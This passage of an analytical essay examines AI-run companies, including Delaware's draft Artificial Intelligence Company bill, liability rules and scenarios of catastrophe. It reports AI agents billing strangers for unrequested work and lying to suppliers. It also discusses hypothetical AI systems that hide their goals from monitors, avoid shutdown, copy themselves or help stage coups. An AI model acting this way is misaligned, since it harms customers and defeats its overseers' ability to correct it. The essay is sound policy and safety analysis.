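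LoPucki's last reason is that governments compete for the revenue from registering companies, so a state that imposed strict rules would lose business to one that did not. Company fees and taxes supplied 27% of Delaware's budget in 2004. They now supply about a third, or more than $2 billion a year, according to Spotlight Delaware, a local news site.

All four reasons apply equally to the shell companies that money launderers use, and governments have not managed to control those, so LoPucki's pessimism is credible. But it matters only if people want to give up control of their companies, which LoPucki suggests some would do to avoid liability. A founder could set a general goal such as maximising profit, surrender control and still program the company to send the profits back. If the algorithm later committed a crime, prosecutors might be unable to prove that the founder intended it. So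 far, though, Andon Labs and Skyfall AI have kept ownership of the businesses they gave to AI, so careless owners are a more pressing problem today than companies without owners.

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware may give AI-run companies a legal form of their own. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered in the state, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500. Several states already recognise businesses governed by blockchain software, but Delaware's plan would specifically allow an AI agent to be a company's manager.

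The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which an AI agent manages without routine human supervision. An AIC would have exactly one member. If the company lost its agent, the member would have to run the business and appoint a new agent within 30 days.

AICs could operate only in a regulatory sandbox, where officials let firms try something new under supervision and with some rules lifted. A committee with ten voting members, including Delaware's Secretary of State, its Attorney General and the Chief Justice of its Supreme Court, would normally decide on an application within 30 days. Applicants would have to describe the risks to customers and outsiders, plan how to end the test, and swear that they can shut the agent down. They could ask for exemptions from particular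 state rules, though the agency that enforces a rule could refuse. Criminal and consumer-protection law would still apply in full. Nobody could challenge the committee's decisions in court.

Thirty days is a short time to judge how an AI will manage a company for up to two years. The draft requires no test of the agent beforehand, although the committee could ask for one. The member could later change the agent's training and abilities without amending the operating agreement, as long as the agreement's summary of them stayed accurate. In Andon Labs' simulations, new versions of a model sometimes behaved much worse than old ones given the same instructions.

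The main duties during a test would be as follows.

- **Capital.** The company must be able to pay its debts, and its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum that the Secretary of State sets. It must hold at least that minimum in cash. The draft gives no figure.
- **Logging.** The agent must document every action in a signed record. The member must keep the company's records, including everything the agent receives and produces, for at least two years after the test.
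- **Disclosure.** Before dealing with anyone, the company must tell them who owns it, that its owner has a liability shield, that Delaware does not endorse it, when the test will end and how to complain.

The Secretary of State could suspend a test immediately and order the company to dissolve if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the member had broken the law or was about to. The Secretary could also do so if the member acted outside the approved purpose or harmed Delaware's residents. The member could appeal only to the committee.

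An AIC could do any lawful business except banking. It could not own another AIC, and it would dissolve if it had no member. These two rules block both of Bayern's methods for AICs, but somebody could still try them with ordinary LLCs.

The definitions also exclude individual customers, though less obviously. An AIC may test its business only with a "counterparty", which must be an entity, and the draft does not count individuals as entities. On this wording, an AIC could not sell to the public as Andon's shop in San Francisco does, which is Quinn's example of an AI-run business. This may be a drafting mistake, since the AIC must also tell counterparties where to take consumer complaints.

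Each test could last up to 24 months. The sandbox would close 30 months after it opened, and the Act would expire 36 months after becoming law unless legislators extended it.

### The liability shield

Under the draft, a member is not liable for an AIC's debts merely because it is the member. If the company had enough capital when it acted, creditors also cannot hold the member liable by arguing that the company was only the member's instrument or agent. The member loses this protection if it used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or if it let the company trade outside its stated purpose and knew, or should have known, that this was happening.

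Fraud normally requires knowledge and intention, and a company could argue that its software has neither. Under the draft, an AIC's agent would be presumed to know whatever it could work out from its training and abilities, and to intend the consequences that a sensible person would foresee. The company would be presumed to know what its agent knew. A victim could therefore sue the company for fraud without finding a guilty human.

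John Nay, who runs the legal-AI company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, defend the plan in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). They argue that prohibiting AI-run companies would fail, and that giving them a legal form would make their conduct traceable and give victims a specific entity to sue. If the United States does not accommodate such companies, they write, the activity will move offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach.

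LoPucki's account of how easily companies move supports that last claim, but also raises doubts about who would join the sandbox. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield is the incentive, and compared it to any LLC's. But an owner can already form an ordinary LLC in Delaware, let an AI run it, and get limited liability without the log, disclosures or minimum capital required of an AIC. An AIC would add some legal certainty and perhaps a few exemptions from state rules. The sandbox would probably attract firms that don't mind supervision, so Delaware would learn little from it about firms that object to being supervised.

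Both defenders have a stake in the plan. Norm Ai leads the partnership that is developing the framework. Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee that admits companies, and told a public meeting in June that a new type of company would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues". This is the competition for fees that LoPucki described. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but they are a reason to want a more independent judge of whether the test has succeeded.

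Critics disagree about whether the shield is too weak or too strong. *Alternative Entities* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that the law professor Ann Lipton doubts it would protect owners as intended. Jenkins asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considers the shield too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

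The draft gives some support to both views. A member must add whatever money the company needs to stay adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce this duty. Read literally, this nearly abolishes limited liability, because a company that owes more than it owns is by definition short of capital. But the draft also limits what creditors can claim from a member once the company has dissolved, so a member might try to escape the duty by dissolving the company quickly.

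The shield is also strengthened by a rule that only an entity can apply to the sandbox. A shopkeeper would first have to form, say, an LLC to be the AIC's member, so even when the member has to pay, the shopkeeper's own house would normally be safe. The applicant must also prove that it has enough capital, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

The bill's future is uncertain. Quinn reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced it in the General Assembly, and Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027. To pass, the bill would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house. On 26 October James Comer, who chairs the Oversight Committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Delaware's governor asking for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. He warned that his inquiry could lead to a federal law restricting state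 AI initiatives.

### A-corps and human responsibility

Before anyone can be held responsible for harm caused by an AI, the victim has to find out whose AI it was. This is difficult because AI agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear, and what looks like one agent may be several models working together. In *How to Count AIs*, Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose addressing this with an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court, and each action taken in its name would be traceable to an owner.

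An A-corp is also meant to give the AI side a stable identity. An agent in charge of valuable assets would have a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. The group would then act consistently enough for fines to influence it, even if no human was to blame.

The idea of a traceable owner is sound regardless of the other claims. The claim about incentives needs evidence, because it holds only if agents care about the company's assets and guard them sensibly. The AI chief executive in Project Vend was generous with its company's money, and a fine may do little to deter an agent like that.

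Like an A-corp, Delaware's AIC would have a named owner, but that owner could be another company. The draft requires an individual to act as the committee's point of contact, but that person would not necessarily own any of the company or be liable for its debts.

Others think that responsibility should stay with human owners and managers. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 against making AI systems legal persons, because people could use them to escape the consequences of their own decisions. A victim might successfully sue an AI system and find that it had no money to pay. Ordinary companies can be abused in the same way, so this is partly an objection to limited liability itself, but it is stronger for an AI-run company because there is no human manager to punish.

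Existing law leans towards human responsibility. According to The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026), when a company mishandles its legal relationships with AI suppliers, the liability falls on the company, and in Delaware on the directors and officers who oversee its systems, rather than on the supplier. In practice, though, directors rarely pay. *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box* quotes the Delaware courts' test for failures of oversight, which requires a "sustained or systematic failure", a standard the court itself described as quite high. Damages in such cases usually go to the company, so an outsider whom the company has cheated benefits only indirectly.

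German law has a stricter rule, which LoPucki quotes. Shareholders of a limited company who deliberately or through gross negligence let a person who cannot legally be a director manage the company are liable to it for the resulting damage. The rule refers to a person, so it may not cover an AI, but a legislature could extend it to owners who let an AI run their company.

Human responsibility and the A-corp are compatible. A victim needs both a rule that the owner must pay and a way to find the owner.

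### One set of false invoices

Suppose an AI runs a business that supplies offices with coffee and stationery. Its owner has told it to increase revenue and rarely looks at the accounts. The AI bills local firms for deliveries they never ordered, much as an agent in Bottleneck Labs' trial billed strangers for unrequested work. A hundred firms pay $150 each without checking, and the AI spends the $15,000 on advertising. When the firms demand refunds, the business has $6,000 in cash, no other assets and no debts besides the refunds. The table leaves out fines and legal costs.

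| Legal arrangement | Who pays | What each firm gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability claim against the model's developer | Probably nobody, since the loss is purely financial | $0 |
| No company; the AI is the owner's tool | The owner, partly from savings | $150 |
| Ordinary LLC with a human owner | The company, until its money runs out | $60 |
| Bayern's pair of companies | The company, until its money runs out | $60 |
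| Delaware AIC | The company, then perhaps its member | $60 to $150 |
| A-corp with ordinary limited liability | The company, until its money runs out | $60 |
| Rule that the human owner must pay | The owner, partly from savings | $150 |

The firms receive the same amount from the ordinary LLC as from Bayern's companies, but the ordinary LLC has a human owner they can complain to. That owner might be personally liable for ignoring earlier complaints and will probably at least switch the AI off. With Bayern's companies, the firms have nobody to complain to unless they can show that the founder set out to cheat people, and the algorithm could start billing again next week through a new company.

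The outcome for the AIC depends on how a court reads the member's duty to add capital. If the minimum were $10,000, the company would need just over $25,000 in assets to cover the refunds and keep the minimum, but it has $6,000. The member would owe it a little over $19,000, which would repay every firm in full. If the member is an LLC without that much money, or avoids the duty by dissolving the AIC, the firms could receive $60 each.

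An AIC's log would help the firms as well. It would contain every invoice and possibly the AI's reasoning about them, and the draft's presumptions about intent would make it hard for the company to call the bills an accident. The log could also hurt the member. Because the member can read any of the company's records, the firms could argue that it should have known the business had gone beyond its stated purpose. A member who never looked at the log would be in a weak position, even if the log contained thousands of entries a day, more than anyone could realistically read.

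Making the human owner pay is the best solution here, and it gives owners a reason to check what their AI is doing. But it works only because the sum is small. If 100,000 firms had paid, the owner would owe $15 million in refunds and go bankrupt long before repaying them. Compulsory insurance would help, as it does for cars, but an insurer would need to estimate how often AI managers commit fraud, and the trials so far have been too short and too few for that. Limiting how much the AI can bill before a person looks at the invoices would be cheaper and wouldn't require a new kind of company.

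## How delegated organisations could lead to catastrophe

If an AI-run business cheats its customers, courts, banks and competitors can still limit the damage. But some researchers think that widespread delegation to AI could cause irreparable harm, such as human extinction or people permanently losing control over their future. People might slowly lose influence because firms stop needing them. An AI system with unintended goals might use a company to gain power. Or a few owners might use perfectly obedient AI systems to take over a country.

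None of this has happened, so the evidence is mostly arguments, stories and historical comparisons. But each route to catastrophe depends on several claims, some much better supported than others.

### Losing influence gradually

The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story about a "production web" (Critch, 2021, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*). Companies adopt software that advises managers, and soon the software manages staff directly. Firms that automate less fall behind. The most automated firms, in industries such as materials and construction, increasingly trade with one another, until together they can operate without anyone else. Their goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that the firms harm consumers, and their deals are too fast for auditors to follow. Eventually the firms use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

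Critch then describes a version in which engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and another in which the banks automate as well. The ending stays the same because competition to produce more drives every version. Shutting down one company would change little, which Critch compares to a group that keeps walking to a restaurant if one person wanders off.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a broader argument about the economy, culture and the state, in which no AI system has to plot against anyone. Applied to firms, it has four premises:

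1. Competition rewards firms that delegate more decisions to AI.
2. Those firms need fewer people.
3. People have influence over institutions partly because institutions need them.
4. No firm can safely stop delegating alone.

**Competition rewards delegation.** AI systems work around the clock, firms can copy them cheaply, and the minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes that cover human workers don't apply to them. One reader of Critch's story objected that it assumes much of the economy always makes the most efficient change, when large firms can stay inefficient for years and customers may rebel. A firm could also automate every task and keep its human managers, so competition would produce delegated organisations only if it rewarded delegating management too. So far it hasn't, since AI managers have mostly lost money in trials with real businesses.

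The reply is that human approval takes time. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Critch and Stuart Russell, who expect automated companies to prefer dealing with each other because it is faster. That is plausible for buying advertising space, but less so for signing a five-year lease, where a day's delay makes almost no difference.

**Automated firms need fewer people.** Earlier machines also replaced workers, who found other things to do. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect this to happen again, with more and more people employed to control AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a calculator still needed someone who knew what to calculate, while AI can increasingly do that part too. In a simple model they present, wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. Good employment figures therefore can't rule out a later collapse,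 which also makes the claim hard to test until automation is well advanced.

**People's influence depends partly on their usefulness.** Governments rely on people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and workers can strike. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens and listen to them less. People might still keep their rights if nobody needed their work. Pensioners have plenty of political influence, and Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and most Norwegians of working age have jobs and pay taxes. No country has had a whole population that it didn't need, so these comparisons prove little either way.

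Owning shares might protect people instead. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's counterexample of England's landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats stayed rich, however, so their decline resembles what the paper calls relative disempowerment, in which people live well but decide less and less. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food.

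**No firm can stop alone.** A government can impose the same rule on all firms, as it does with a minimum wage. But firms can spend their profits on influencing governments, as tobacco companies did for decades, and countries compete for business. In one version of Critch's scenario, countries with loose rules boom, and strict ones either relax their rules or lose importance. LoPucki expected similar competition over company law.

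Governments could also tax AI and support people who lose their jobs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) favours such measures, because in its model the danger is that people without work can't afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this would only replace one problem with another, because citizens who depend on the state for support have less influence over it once it no longer needs their taxes.

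The argument is fairly convincing about a loss of influence but much less so about extinction. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption looks reasonable at present. It is more doubtful that the loss of influence would be permanent, since voters would have many years to notice and object. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the change might look like prosperity while it was happening. In 2024 Critch put the chance of extinction through a gradual handover at 50%, but this is a personal estimate, and the argument doesn't provide a probability.

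### A company as cover

In the gradual route, every AI system may be doing what its owner asked. The second route starts with a system that has a goal its principals never intended. It hides this goal, or nobody checks, and it uses a company to gain capabilities it lacks as software. A company can hold money, rent computers and employ people who follow instructions without knowing what they are for, and each purchase looks like ordinary business.

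In Critch's faster version of the production web, a company releases free software for automated bargaining, and developers use it to build organisations that arrange deals by email. The organisations' real objectives are whatever their training produced. They buy computing power to improve their bargaining, and run anonymous news sites that leak true information to make companies more willing to deal with them. One organisation buys control of large property companies, hires about 100,000 carpenters to build free houses, and gives cars and yachts to homeowners who might object. During the second year, people realise that the organisations' aims conflict with human survival, but by then the organisations are too well defended and too useful to stop.

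A system would need several abilities to do this:

- earn more than it spends for months or years
- keep to a plan for that long
- persuade and direct people who don't know its purpose
- hide that purpose from owners, auditors and monitoring software
- obtain computing power that its owner can't switch off
- withstand courts, police and perhaps armies once they find out.

Current models have some of these abilities in weak form. In trials they have hired staff and lied to simulated suppliers, but they have also lost money and forgotten their own orders. The ability to hide may matter most, because it affects whether people have time to respond to the other abilities. Frontier models are already becoming harder to monitor.

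The agent that invoiced strangers in the trials was trying to make money, as its prompt told it to, so its misconduct is not evidence of a hidden goal. But an unintended goal can be as ordinary as making money. If an AI keeps maximising revenue when its owner would want it to stop, it already has an unintended goal. It also has a reason to avoid being shut down, because a shutdown would end the revenue.

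Narayanan and Kapoor make a more general objection in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They argue that many limits on an AI system's power are outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a bank can refuse an account to even a very clever system. They think people can control AI without first making sure that it has the right goals, and that controlling it this way doesn't look especially hard. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this and five other claims.

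External limits work well for a coding agent confined to one folder but less well for an AI that runs a company, because acquiring money, contracts and staff is part of its job. Even so, one rogue company would face banks, rivals and police with AI of their own. The danger is greater if those organisations use copies of the same model, which might share the rogue AI's goals, or if the rogue AI has already copied itself into other companies, as LoPucki feared.

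### Owners whose staff cannot refuse

An organisation without employees could also be dangerous because its AI does exactly what its owner wants. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse an order or report it. If AI replaces them, a leader may no longer need anyone's agreement.

In 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy left office rather than obey. A third official carried out the order, but the refusals caused an uproar that helped to end Nixon's presidency.

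History also suggests that a coup needs few supporters. In 1967, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. But both coups succeeded because other forces didn't intervene. In established democracies, plotters can expect soldiers to stay loyal to the constitution, which is presumably why few people attempt coups there. Automating even part of an army could therefore make a coup much easier.

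AI staff might not obey illegal orders. Developers can train models to refuse them, and a model might refuse more reliably than a frightened conscript. Davidson and colleagues accept that there will be pressure to train models this way. They worry about cases such as a military system trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no rule for when the two conflict. In a crisis, an army might use such a system despite this gap.

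They also worry that the head of an AI company could have its AI workers build a secret loyalty into the next model, which would then pass it on to its successors. The public can therefore rely on a model's refusals only as far as it can trust whoever trained the model. Researchers have already trained models that conceal a goal, though in 2025 Davidson and colleagues considered this deception basic and easy to discover.

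This route assumes a large supply of AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design and strategy. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could perform about 10²³ computing operations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion digital workers. The actual number is very uncertain, but even a million would be a very large staff.

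Davidson and colleagues mention, without judging how likely it is, that a company could outgrow the state without force, by legally buying most of a country's resources. Suppose a company accounts for 1% of a country's output and grows by 50% a year while everything else grows by 3%. It would produce more than half of the country's output after about 12 years. At 20% a year it would take about 30 years, which gives rivals and competition authorities much more time to respond. Davidson and colleagues think the risk of a coup is much lower, though still serious, if several AI companies have similar capabilities.

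Human control is no protection here. The owner could approve every order personally, in which case the AI would rate low on a scale of autonomy. The danger comes from how much the AI can do and how few people direct it.

Someone who used AI in this way might not keep power for long. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that the plotter would have to trust the AI and could hardly use people to check it. If the AI had its own goals, it could then take power itself.

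### The case for slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any of this could happen quickly. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building a product with it, and the much slower process of people and organisations learning to use it. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

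They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for detecting sepsis did well in the company's own tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Regulators also react to new dangers. After automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, they introduced circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices fall too fast.

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, likewise mock writers who assume advanced AI will magically dissolve human institutions. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) counters that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

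Slow adoption is a stronger objection to scenarios of sudden takeover or coup than to gradual disempowerment, which is slow by definition, although a delay would still give people longer to respond. New companies can also avoid the delay. An old factory had to reorganise before it could benefit from electric motors, but an AI-run company started from scratch has no existing practices to change. Such companies can also appear first in unregulated trades like online retail, where no inspector has to approve them.

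Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, concede a similar point about misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view on jobs but not on safety (Thompson, 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*).

### One fault in a million devices

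Even AI systems with narrow powers can cause mass harm. Suppose a faulty update makes a million thermostats switch on 3-kilowatt electric heaters at the same moment. Demand would rise by 3 gigawatts, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors, and the grid might fail. This could happen even though each thermostat controls only one home, because the update's author in effect controls a million.

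Shared faults are dangerous even when failures are rare. Suppose 1,000 AI-run shops each have a 1% chance per year of placing a food order that causes mass food poisoning. If the shops fail independently, about ten fail each year, and almost never more than 30. If they all use the same model and share one fault, none fail in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 fail together in the other year. The average number of failures is the same, but hospitals could cope with ten mass poisonings much more easily than with a thousand at once.

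Something similar already happens with computing services. On 20 October 2025, an outage at Amazon's cloud service cut off critical services for many unrelated users (Woods 2025, *When AI agents misbehave*). With AI, the failure may also be harder to notice. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that agents with a shared weakness can all reach the same wrong answer with high confidence, so a supervisor will see only agreement.

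Using different suppliers and sending updates to a few devices first would reduce this risk. Both cost money, and a firm that skips them will look better managed until something goes wrong.

### Which remedies block which route

| Remedy | Gradual loss of influence | AI with unintended goals | Owners seizing power | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build no fully autonomous agents | Slows it, if most countries agree | Blocks much of it | Does little | The benefits of unattended work |
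| Limit the scope of delegation | Slows it | Restricts money, staff and computing power | Helps if the limits also bind owners | Lost efficiency, and enforcement |
| Require people in certain posts | Keeps some people necessary | Adds people who might notice | Blocks much of it, if they can refuse | Wages and delay |
| Train AI to refuse illegal orders | Does little | May make correction harder | Helps, unless the owner controls the training | Wrongful refusals |

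In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues propose a ban on fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control. A ban would make it harder for a system to extend its own powers. However, the boundary is unclear, because coding agents routinely write and run code, and someone would have to decide which constraints count.

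They argue that risk rises as users give up control. That is often true of one system doing one job, but the thermostat example shows that user control is a poor basis for comparing the risks of different systems. A ban could also lead to more deaths if it covered systems that are safer than people. A 2017 RAND Corporation report, cited by Semafor, found that releasing driverless cars once they were only a little safer than human drivers, instead of waiting for much better ones, could prevent hundreds of thousands of deaths over three decades.

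Limits on scope address the danger more directly. A law could stop AI systems from owning assets, or cap what a company's AI may spend without a person's decision. Kulveit and colleagues propose such measures but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a limit prevents, the more a firm gains by evading it, for example by splitting a large business into 50 companies that each stay under the cap. If only some countries adopt the limits, the richest economies may end up being those where people have the least influence.

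To prevent coups, the limits have to apply to people as well. Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage one, and that armies buy AI from several suppliers, which would also reduce the risk of shared faults.

They also want AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. This conflicts with preventing the second route, because a system that can reject its owner's orders is harder to correct if its own goals are wrong. A sensible compromise might be a system that can refuse to act but never resists being shut down. An owner planning a coup could still shut it down and replace it with a more obedient one, but would need to find a supplier.

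Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, strengthening society's defences instead of restricting AI companies. Their examples include helping hospitals and power grids find security flaws, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They argue that restrictions on dangerous models are brittle, because openly available models are only months behind the best. Resilience would limit the damage from misuse and shared faults, whoever caused them, but would do less about owners who take power legally or firms that gradually stop needing people. It also depends on competent government, which they admit is in short supply.

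The most direct answer to the third route is to require organisations to keep people in certain posts. A law could require people to authorise the use of weapons, the training of new models and very large payments. The cost would be small for an army or a big AI company, but two extra salaries could put a corner shop out of business, so the rule should depend on an organisation's power. A badly written law would allow a director who signs whatever the AI proposes, or one whom the owner can dismiss for saying no. The people in these posts would therefore need time to examine a decision, access to information that the AI hasn't selected for them, and protection from dismissal if they refuse.
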